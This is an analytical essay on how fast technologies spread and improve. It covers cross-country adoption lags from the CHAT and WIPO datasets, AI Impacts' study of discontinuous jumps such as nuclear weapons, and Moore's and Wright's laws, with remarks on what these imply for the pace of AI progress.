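A reasonable estimate is that the climb through the middle of the adoption curve became twice as fast between 1946 and 1980, though this may be somewhat too high because the curves' ceilings are uncertain. That increase is much smaller than the gap between 46 years for electricity and 7 for the internet suggests. Much of that gap comes from inconsistent start dates, and some comes from comparing a network that utilities had to build from nothing with a service that could run over existing telephone lines. There is no good evidence that the whole time from invention to mass ownership has fallen steadily.

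Adoption may also speed up and slow down in waves. Reaction Wheel argues that the first products of a new technology spread slowly while people build infrastructure and learn what the products are for, and that later products spread faster because that groundwork is already done. This would explain why the personal computer spread more slowly than television. But the argument rests on two waves, electricity and computing, which are too few to establish a cycle.

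Fast adoption doesn't prove that a product matters much. The electric carving knife reached about a third of American homes in seven years, roughly as fast as the internet reached a quarter of the population. The blender took three times as long to reach that share of homes, yet far more homes have one today. Many owners tried the electric knife and gave it up, so the number of homes that had one is a poor measure of how much people used it.

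These are good reasons not to extend the historical trend very far. Epoch AI extended its trend lines to 2022 and got about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and 13 years to reach 70 percent. ChatGPT appears to have reached the lower thresholds much faster. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Technology Liberation Front (2009) quotes, joked that on a straight-line trend everyone alive in 2100 would adopt a personal teleporter in the year it appeared. On Epoch AI's line, the time to reach 70 percent would fall to zero even sooner, in the 2070s. If the time to reach 10 percent stayed at 8 years, the two lines would cross in about 2040, after which new products would have to reach 70 percent of homes before they reached 10 percent, which is impossible.

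## Adoption lags across countries: from spindles to mobile networks

Nobody recorded when most technologies arrived in most countries, so economists estimate the dates from the growth of national totals, such as the amount of electricity generated or the number of telephone lines. These estimates are the main evidence that new technologies reach countries sooner after their invention than old ones did.

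### Total use and usage lags

Most of this research relies on the CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology) dataset, which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled with colleagues. It covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over the past 200 years, according to Comin and Mestieri's *Technology Diffusion* (2014). Because surveys of individual users are rare, CHAT mostly records total use relative to a country's population or economy. For bank cards, for example, it records transactions per person, which combines how many people use cards with how often they use them.

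A country's "usage lag" for a technology is the number of years since the United States last had the same level of use. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain's usage lag for personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. But a usage lag doesn't show whether Uruguay got electricity late or got it early and used little of it.

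The logistic curve often fits such totals poorly, so it is not much help in separating the two. In the 2008 study by Comin and his coauthors, it fit 53 percent of 3,921 national series poorly, about half of those because use kept growing.

### Reading an arrival date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used a different curve to estimate when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. Comin and Martí Mestieri later extended the method to measure intensity as well. A simplified version of their curve is:

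log output = β1 + β2·t + β3·ln(t − τ − D)

t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. "Output" can be either what the technology produces, such as kilowatt-hours, or the number of machines in use. β1 sets the level of the curve and β2 is a steady trend. The last term is concave, meaning it rises steeply at first and then flattens.

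According to this formula, output grows each year by β2 + β3/(years since arrival). Suppose somebody invents a machine in 1900, β2 is 2 percent a year, and β3 is 1.

| Country | Arrival | Growth in 1950 | Growth in 1960 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1910 | 4.5 percent | 4 percent | 100 |
| B | 1940 | 12 percent | 7 percent | 100 |
| C, which uses half as much | 1910 | 4.5 percent | 4 percent | 50 |

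Because the machine arrived late in Country B, its use is still growing fast in 1950, and growth slows sharply over the next ten years. Country C's curve has the same shape as A's but is lower at every date. An economist can therefore estimate the lag from how quickly growth is slowing, and the intensity from the height of the curve. Here the adopter is a whole country, so intensity covers both how many of its people use the technology and how much they use it.

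The concave shape comes from an economic model. A draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) treats a technology as a series of improving versions. The first few versions a country adopts each raise productivity a good deal, and later ones add less. The full equation also accounts for national income and wages, since richer countries buy more of most things but pay more to produce them.

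Comin and Mestieri first estimated each technology's trend and curvature from American, British and French data, which go back furthest. They then assumed that both were the same in every country and estimated each country's lag and intensity. Comin and Hobijn had tested the assumption of a common curvature and found no significant conflict with it in 69 percent of cases, so it may be wrong in almost a third.

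The method also needs figures from the early years. A century after arrival, the concave term in the example adds 1 percent a year to growth, and ten years later it adds 0.9 percent. That change is too small to detect in rough historical data, so an early arrival is hard to date if the figures start late.

### An average of 41 years

The latest estimates come from Fink and colleagues, the WIPO economists, who studied 31 technologies in 139 countries. They used 25 older technologies from CHAT and added solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The average adoption lag was 41 years. Average lags were longest for steam and motor ships (119 years) and mechanical spindles (117 years), and shortest for 4G (2 years).

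Earlier studies found similar average lags. Comin and Hobijn reported 47 years in their draft and 45 in the published article. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017) reported 42. All of these studies draw on much the same data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The lags also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 35 years, almost as large as the average. They depend more on the technology than on the country. When Fink and colleagues consider each factor alone, differences between technologies account for 58 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 28 percent.

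Each estimate covers one technology in one country, and only 1,275 of the 2,233 estimates (57 percent) were usable. Fink and colleagues rejected an estimate if it was statistically imprecise or if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The ten years allow for error, since a technology cannot arrive before it is invented. Nearly all the estimates for personal computers passed (63 of 64), but only 49 of 139 passed for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G.

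The rejected countries are probably not typical. Comin and Mestieri found that most of their implausible estimates came from series that missed the start of diffusion, which is most likely for early adopters. The 2G figures begin in 2000, nine years after the first launch, so a country that had already built its network by then would show almost no curve. Only 15 of the 98 usable estimates for the three mobile standards come from advanced economies, although the 17 such countries in the study could have supplied up to 51.

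### A halving every 62 years

To measure the acceleration, Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention. The coefficient was −0.0111, so the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent with each later year of invention and halves about every 62 years (ln(2)/0.0111). On the fitted line, a technology invented in 1820 took about 77 years to reach the average country, one invented in 1882 took 39 and one invented in 1944 took 20.

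The adoption lag fell faster in developing economies than in advanced ones. For an invention of 1820, the fitted lag is 93 years in developing economies and 39 in advanced ones. The two fitted lines meet at a lag of about 13 years for inventions of around 1980. Extending them past that date would imply that developing economies receive new technologies before advanced ones, which is a good reason not to extend them.

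Truncation bias could explain some of the decline, because the data end in 2023, only 14 years after the launch of 4G. But within 14 years of their invention, cars had reached a little over a tenth of the countries with usable estimates, personal computers half, and 4G practically all. This comparison leaves out countries without usable estimates, but truncation alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

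### Which event counts as the invention?

Inconsistent starting dates are a more serious problem. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) lists the starting event for each of the older technologies in an appendix, and these events are just as mixed. The next table shows some of those events beside the average lags from Fink and colleagues.

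| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | First regular service, 1825 | 78 years |
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | 49 years |
| 2G | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 years |
| 3G | Launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G | Launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |
| Telephone | Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 years |
| Passenger aviation | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 28 years |
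| Solar power | Silicon cell, 1954 | 56 years |
| Cellphone | First call from a portable phone, 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric car | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |

The lags for the first five technologies start from regular service or a commercial launch, and those for the other five start from an early working version. Among the first five, the lag still falls from 78 years to 2, so the long decline isn't just due to mixing the two kinds of start date. Among the other five, the lag falls from the telephone to the cellphone, but solar power and electric cars are clear exceptions.

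The electric car's lag depends almost entirely on its starting date. A 37-year lag from 1973 puts the average arrival in 2010, so counting from 2010 would give no lag. Elsewhere in the same report, WIPO dates the lithium-ion car battery's first prototype to 1979 and its entry into the Norwegian market to 2008. Counting from 2008 gives electric cars a lag of two years, the same as 4G. In their chapter of the report, Fink and colleagues attribute the electric car's long lag to missing charging stations and late government incentives. Both may have delayed it, but for much of that time engineers were still developing a battery good enough to sell.

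Solar power's lag would also shrink, from 56 years to 27, if it started from the market entry that WIPO puts in 1983.

4G's lag would be longer if it were measured from the first proposals for the standard rather than from the first network launch. Engineers had to agree on the standard and build equipment before anyone could launch a network. If that took five years, the lag would be seven years instead of two.

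Whether 4G is a new technology is also debatable. Comin and Hobijn's model distinguishes a radically new technology, such as the first tractor, from a new version of an old one, such as a better tractor. 4G looks more like a new version, since it was the fourth generation of a service that already had customers, companies and radio masts. The original cellphone reached the average country in about 1987, only four years after Americans could first buy the service. Counted from each generation's launch, the four lags are about 4, 8, 7 and 2 years, so they did not shrink steadily.

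The lags for electric cars and all three mobile standards may also partly reflect when international agencies began collecting figures. An arrival date estimated from the curve can't be later than a country's first recorded figure, and for these technologies the average arrival falls within a year of the start of the data.

### Coverage instead of use

The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A company can cover a million people by putting up a few masts in a capital city, before any of them buys a 4G phone. The equivalent for electricity would be to count every house that a power line passes, whether or not it is connected. The figures for most older technologies instead measure things people used, such as telephone lines, tractors or passenger-kilometers by rail.

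Coverage is a reasonable measure of whether people could use a network, but it usually comes before use. So part of the drop in adoption lag from 14 years for the cellphone to 2 for 4G comes from measuring coverage instead of use.

### Has adoption sped up since 1990?

Fink and colleagues also ran the regression separately for technologies invented before and after 1990. For the later group, which contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, the lag fell by 5.7 percent with each later year of invention, a rate that would halve it every 12 years. The 90 country estimates make this result look precise, but they share only three invention dates, so the line in effect runs through three points, with lags of 8, 7 and 2 years.

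Nearly all of the fall in lags comes from 4G. If 4G's lag were measured from a date five years earlier, the three lags would be 8, 7 and 7 years, and there would be almost no trend. Fink and colleagues also found that lags fell faster in advanced economies than in developing ones after 1990, but they advise caution because that comparison includes only 12 estimates from advanced economies.

The abstract of their paper exaggerates the recent change in another way. It says that adoption lags declined from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years "post-2000". The paper's own table gives different averages, if each country's estimate counts equally:

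| Year of invention | Average lag | Country estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 55 years | 818 |
| 1950 and later | 16.5 years | 457 |
| After 2000 (3G and 4G only) | 5 years | 75 |

The abstract's "post-2000" is probably a mistake for "post-1950", because 15 years is close to the average for everything invented since 1950. A literal reading would put the whole fall to 15 years around 2000, but most of the difference is between the technologies of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and those of the following decades.

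The slower, longer acceleration is much better supported. Comin and Mestieri estimated a coefficient of −0.0106 from the 25 older technologies alone, which implies that the lag halved every 65 years. Fink and colleagues' coefficient for inventions before 1990 implies that it halved every 75 years. Neither result depends on the mobile standards. Comin and Hobijn also found that adoption sped up throughout the past two centuries, so computers and recent globalization can't be the whole explanation.

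The exact rate is less certain than these figures suggest, because the older starting dates are also inconsistent. Steamships are dated from an American patent of 1788, for example, while railways are dated only from when trains ran on a schedule.

### Generative AI on the chart

In the summary of its 2026 report, WIPO plots average adoption lags against the year of invention, with generative AI as the last point. WIPO cites the working paper by Fink and colleagues as the chart's source, but the paper's table of lags doesn't include generative AI. In their chapter, Fink and colleagues say they left it out of the analysis because it is too new to have the long-run data they need.

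The point seems to rest instead on WIPO's statement that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. That may well be true, but a country needs only a few users to count. By the same standard, the car reached a country when someone first imported one, which in many places was probably long before the date an economist would infer from the growth in car numbers.

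The chart also measures generative AI's lag from the release of a finished product that anyone with an internet connection could use, while it measures the electric car's lag from a prototype that nobody could buy. ChatGPT became available worldwide exceptionally quickly, but the chart can't show how much faster it spread than 4G or the telephone. Surveys of how many people use generative AI, and how often, are better evidence of its spread.

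### Intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in adoption lags between Western and other countries narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. On their fitted line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 68 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1973 about 30 percent as intensively.

This can be consistent with an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 percent a year. A country that receives the telephone late catches up for a while, as country B does in the example above. If it also uses telephones less intensively, it stops catching up while its use is still lower, like country C. Comin and Mestieri found that this lasting gap was wider for newer technologies.

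Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. That figure appears to be the average for all countries, including the advanced economies, whose average is set at 100 percent. Without the advanced economies, the average falls to about 43 percent.

They also find that the gap has begun to close for the newest technologies. Intensity in developing economies relative to advanced economies fell by 0.29 percent with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, but rose by 1.2 percent for those invented after. The post-1990 figure again comes only from the three mobile standards. The next table, whose averages include the advanced economies, shows why that matters.

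| Technology | What the figures count | Average intensity, advanced economies = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cellphones | Users | 43 |
| Internet | People with access | 44 |
| Personal computers | Computers | 50 |
| 2G | People within reach of a signal | 110 |
| 3G | People within reach of a signal | 98 |
| 4G | People within reach of a signal | 135 |

A cellphone and a 2G network are largely the same technology, yet poorer countries appear far behind in the cellphone row and slightly ahead in the 2G row. Some of the difference may be real, because the cellphone figures are older and many people in poor countries have bought phones since. But once a rich country's network covers everyone, the country can't pull further ahead on coverage, however much more its people use the network. The estimates also adjust for the size of the economy, so a poor country that covers as many people as a rich one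 may get a higher score.

The mobile figures show that signals reached poor countries quickly. They don't cover calls, data or phones, so they can't show that people there used the networks more. Fink and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as "compelling evidence" that developing countries skipped fixed telephone lines and adopted mobile networks more intensively than rich countries. Wind power is better evidence of convergence because its figures measure electricity generated. Its average intensity is 99 percent of the advanced level, although only 32 countries had usable estimates.

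The choice of countries can greatly change such averages. For fertilizer, Comin and Mestieri had usable estimates from 89 countries and found an average intensity of 44 percent of the Western level, while Fink and colleagues had only 20 countries and found 95 percent. The average lags in the two studies were almost the same, at 46 and 48 years. A high average for 2G from 23 countries is therefore somewhat suspect.

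The older divergence in intensity has better support, and it may have contributed a great deal to the income gap between countries. In 1820 the average Western country was 1.9 times as rich per person as the average non-Western one, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as rich. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth, the simulated gap widened by a factor of 2.9, compared with 3.9 in reality. The late arrival of technologies explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explained it in the twentieth.

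This calculation doesn't explain what caused the differences in technology use. Poverty itself could have kept use low, which would make technology look more important than it was. Comin and Mestieri tried to remove this effect by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. They got similar results when they relaxed that assumption, but they had to estimate the effect of income from the histories of the United States, Britain and France and apply it to much poorer countries.

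## Nuclear explosives and other sudden jumps in performance

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Five years later the United States had one about 4,500 times as powerful. The atomic bomb is therefore the standard example of a sudden technological jump. It is also a standard example of fast development, but how long it took to develop depends on the dates chosen, as it does for penicillin.

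Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. American scientists tested the first nuclear bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of radioactivity, 1896 | First bomb test, 1945 | 49 years |
| Discovery of fission, 1938 | First bomb test, 1945 | 6 years 7 months |
| US Army sets up its bomb program, August 1942 | First bomb test, 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
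| Discovery of fission, 1938 | Soviet nuclear power plant, 1954 | about 15 years |
| Discovery of radioactivity, 1896 | Soviet nuclear power plant, 1954 | 58 years |

Nuclear power then needed more years to win a share of the electricity market.

### Time and effort

Calendar years are a poor measure of difficulty when a government can concentrate its effort. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. In total, over 500,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*.

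The Manhattan Project was still a small part of the American war effort. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 trillion that the war cost the United States. The program to build the B-29, the bomber that carried the bombs to Japan, cost more, at about $3 billion in the prices of the time, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

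Money saved time mainly by letting the project try several approaches at once. It pursued both uranium and plutonium, and enriching uranium by several methods in parallel took about half the budget, according to *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015). A poorer program might have tried one method and started again if it failed.

A forecaster could count labor instead of years. If the Manhattan Project's staff averaged 60,000 over three years, it used 180,000 person-years, enough to occupy a program of 2,000 people for 90 years. But much of that labor went into building and running factories, and extra workers can't speed up every step. Anyone who cites the bomb to argue that AI could arrive within a few years of some breakthrough therefore has to show that money can speed up the remaining work.

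Another comparison with AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and has used the nuclear chain reaction as an analogy for how quickly AI might improve. If each splitting atom causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.01, the reaction grows. A small addition of uranium can therefore turn an almost inert pile into a very active one. Grace pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that this suddenness differs from the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. It happens inside one device and doesn't indicate how long people take to build one.

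### How AI Impacts measures a jump

Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied nuclear explosives and other sudden improvements. Some people expect AI to reach human-level ability in a leap, which would leave little time to prepare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how often other technologies had leapt ahead. It covers 38 trends, although Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

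For each new record in a trend, the researchers worked out what the earlier trend would have predicted for that date. They then converted the excess into years:

discontinuity = (new value − predicted value) / earlier yearly rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of measuring a jump in years of progress, in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and progress had been two units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today, but a new machine reaches 800. The excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. Because the predicted value keeps rising during a gap, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once does not count as a jump.

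It is hard to decide what the earlier trend was. The researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned toward exponential when in doubt. They calculated the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen period instead of fitting a line through all the points. If progress sped up, they accepted the faster rate as the new trend only after two surprising records in a row, so both records could count as jumps.

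AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

### The bomb and the first transatlantic flight

Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which on an exponential trend is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The plutonium bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500, which is 2,250 times as much, or a little over 11 more doublings. At the old rate, those would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, based on more detailed data.

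Neither number should be taken literally. A straight line through the same rounded figures rises by only 0.0015 a year and would have taken about three million years to reach 4,500. AI Impacts reports only that the other trends it tried, including a linear one, give more than 3,000 years. The jump was enormous by any of these methods, but the number of years depends mostly on the shape of the curve fitted to a nearly flat trend.

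The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots. The fastest ocean liners had reached about 26 knots in 1909. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 351 years, which implies that the earlier trend was about 0.22 knots a year:

(106 − 26) / 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350 years

The ten years subtracted at the end are the time between the two records. Liners had sped up in the later part of that period, from 18.6 knots in 1884. If the trend started in 1884, the rate would be 0.3 knots a year and the jump would still be large, at about 260 years.

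### Why the first atomic bombs were so powerful

The money spent on the Manhattan Project helps explain why the bomb arrived in 1945, but probably not why it was so much more powerful than TNT. Grace attributes the difference in power mainly to physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear explosives release it from the nucleus, which holds roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy for the same mass.

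A new technology often achieves only a small part of its potential at first. The first turbojet cars to beat cars with piston engines weren't much faster than them. Grace argued that a bomb couldn't start out weak in this way, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, the critical mass. A reader objected in the comments that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon as powerful as about 10 tons of TNT. But it was also very small and still released hundreds of times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. The objection therefore matters less for energy per kilogram, the measure AI Impacts used.

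Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. Making one more plutonium bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and the average for the first nine bombs, including the factories, was about $111,000. The TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the comparison may make nuclear weapons look too expensive. But AI Impacts treated Brookings' $20 billion figure as 2014 dollars when it was in 1996 dollars, and correcting this would raise the average cost of the nuclear bombs by about half.

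Comparing explosives by energy per dollar ignores the work of delivering them. A B-29 could carry about 10 tons of bombs, so dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about 2,000 flights, instead of one with a nuclear bomb. Energy per kilogram therefore mattered a great deal, even if energy per dollar hardly changed.

### The ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

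| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 years |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
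| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 years |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 years |

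Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and the other 48 were departures from trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Some of those 48 jumps look larger than the bomb's when converted into years. The Eiffel Tower, for example, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend, because for more than four thousand years nobody had built anything more than 20 percent taller than the tallest pyramid.

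Several of the large jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily on one measure crossed a threshold on another. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about the speed of an ocean liner. By Grace's rough calculation, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But planes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete. By the time they reached it in 1919, they were much faster, so about 15 years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

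The first intercontinental missile was similarly bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Its actual speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that anything above 2,314 knots would have been a jump of more than a century's progress. Grace thinks someone could have predicted this jump by comparing the speeds of rockets and planes.

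Other jumps happened because people wanted extreme machines and accepted their drawbacks, so a large jump does not prove that a technology was useful. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, was inaccurate and fired a small shell.

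Some very useful technologies produced no jump on the measures studied. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths after penicillin arrived, apparently because the previous drug also worked, although it was much more unpleasant to take. The printing press caused no clear sudden drop in the price of books either, but the output of books in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104.

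Such changes in the rate of progress may matter more than the jumps themselves. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. By 1960 the best explosive was five million times as powerful as TNT. Explosive power had doubled about every year and a half since 1945, compared with about once every five centuries before the war. Grace described the link between jumps and faster growth as a quick observation that needed checking.

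### Objections to the study

AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed abrupt. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions, searched the internet for steep graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for good examples, as *Discover* reported. They kept the cases they could find data for. Given this selection, it is not surprising that 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large, robust jump.

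The researchers agree that 32 percent isn't a normal rate. They call it a loose upper bound for similar trends, and say they mainly wanted to learn how easily large jumps could be found and where they occurred. That is a fair defense, but it means the figure can't be used as the chance of a jump in AI.

Measuring jumps in years also exaggerates progress that follows a slow period. If explosives had been doubling in power every ten years before 1945, the same bomb would have been about 110 years ahead of the trend instead of thousands. The test for robustness doesn't correct this, because a slow trend can still be clear. Years are useful for showing how wrong a forecast based on the old trend would have been, but not for ranking the jumps by importance.

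The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. British warships grew faster and faster before the *Great Eastern*, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship's 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. Grace replies that the jump could hardly have been much bigger, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about a decade later. This is correct, but it also shows that an extrapolation can make a jump disappear by predicting something impossible.

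Jumps also seem easier to find in measures that few people are trying to improve. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's main purpose had no large jumps. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when people care about a measure, they look hard for small improvements and usually find them.

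The Atlantic crossing offers some support for this. Between 1841 and 1909, when shipping lines competed for the record, speed rose in small steps, with only one jump equal to ten years or more of progress at the previous rate. Larger jumps came with aircraft, when fewer people were trying to set a crossing record. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence. It may be even weaker because the records from the liner period are unusually complete, and missing records make gradual progress look abrupt.

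A narrow measure can create a jump almost by itself. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* timed a 140-character message, a length its researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed within weeks. When AI Impacts measured how much information telecommunications could carry and how far, it found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

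A skeptic could therefore object that every technology looks smooth on some measure and abrupt on another, so the exercise proves nothing. The researchers tried to limit this problem by excluding contrived measures, such as seltzer deliveries to Grace's street. They also argued that smooth measures are worth finding because they help people forecast, but a forecaster has to choose the measure before the jump. In the 1930s, a physicist who knew how much energy a nucleus held would have had a better idea of what was possible than someone extending the trend in chemical explosives.

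The data are imperfect too. A January 2023 note on AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) says the page has uncorrected errors, but that its conclusion probably stands. Grace expected that further work might change one or two of the ten large jumps, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Could AI progress jump?

The study shows that large jumps sometimes occur in important technologies, but it doesn't give a single probability that a forecaster could apply to AI. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would imply about a 2 percent chance over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, so a forecaster who considers a given amount of AI progress, instead of a given number of years, would start with a much higher figure. Both numbers come from trends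 chosen because they looked abrupt, and the yearly rate also depends on how many centuries without large jumps the data include.

AI Impacts applied its method to two measures of AI progress: the performance of chess programs and the error rate of programs labeling images in the ImageNet competition. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and helped start the current period of AI research, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image labeling.

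The ImageNet result is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly. The trend was based on two earlier competitions, between which the best error rate fell from 28.2 to 25.8 percent, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4 percent, about three years ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump would have required an error rate below zero. AI Impacts also tried two other ways of expressing the error rate that don't have this limit, and again found no ten-year jump.

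The same difficulty affects any measure that improves quickly. If a system's performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires performance about 1,000 times better than predicted. A model that did ten times better than predicted would be only a little over three years ahead of the trend, but people might have much less time to adapt than they had expected. AI could therefore change very suddenly by ordinary standards without producing what AI Impacts calls a large discontinuity.

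AI could also cross thresholds, as aircraft did when they gained enough range to fly across the Atlantic. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task in 0.6 percent of attempts, but at 99.5 percent per step it will finish in 61 percent. Steady improvement in reliability could then look like a sudden new ability, though someone who tracked the individual steps might predict it.

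*Jolting Technologies*, a paper from July 2025, proposes testing AI for periods in which the growth rate itself is accelerating, and allows that these may coincide with abrupt transitions. AI Impacts' method instead measures how far a single result lies above the old trend. Neither test can replace the other, because a capability could accelerate for years without any single result standing out, or jump once and then return to its old rate of growth.

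## Rates of improvement, from computer chips to AI models

A jump stands out only against a technology's usual rate of improvement, and that rate is itself a common measure of speed. Researchers state it as a yearly percentage or as a doubling time, and convert one into the other with a simple formula:

yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

Here d is the doubling time in days. If performance doubles every 730 days, the yearly factor is the square root of 2, or 1.41, an improvement of 41 percent a year.

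The standard example of a rate of improvement is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold one. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the yearly doubling held for more than 50 years. Over 50 years, yearly doubling would have multiplied the number of components by about a thousand trillion, compared with about 34 million at the slower rate.

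Many other technologies follow a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The same improvement is a larger percentage when expressed as a rise in performance per dollar than as a fall in cost. The price of penicillin fell by about 59 percent a year in the 1940s, so a dollar bought about 140 percent more of it each year. Because a price can't fall by more than 100 percent, comparing one technology's fall in price with another's rise in performance makes the first look slower than it is.

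### Time or experience

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright showed that airplanes became cheaper to build as factories gained experience. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers, however, have applied his law to products whose designs also changed.

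The two laws can be written side by side, with t for time and x for cumulative production:

Moore: cost = a·exp(−mt)

Wright: cost = a·x^(−b)

If production grows at a steady rate g, then x = exp(gt), and Wright's law becomes cost = a·exp(−bgt). This is Moore's law with m = bg, so the two laws can't be told apart while production grows steadily.

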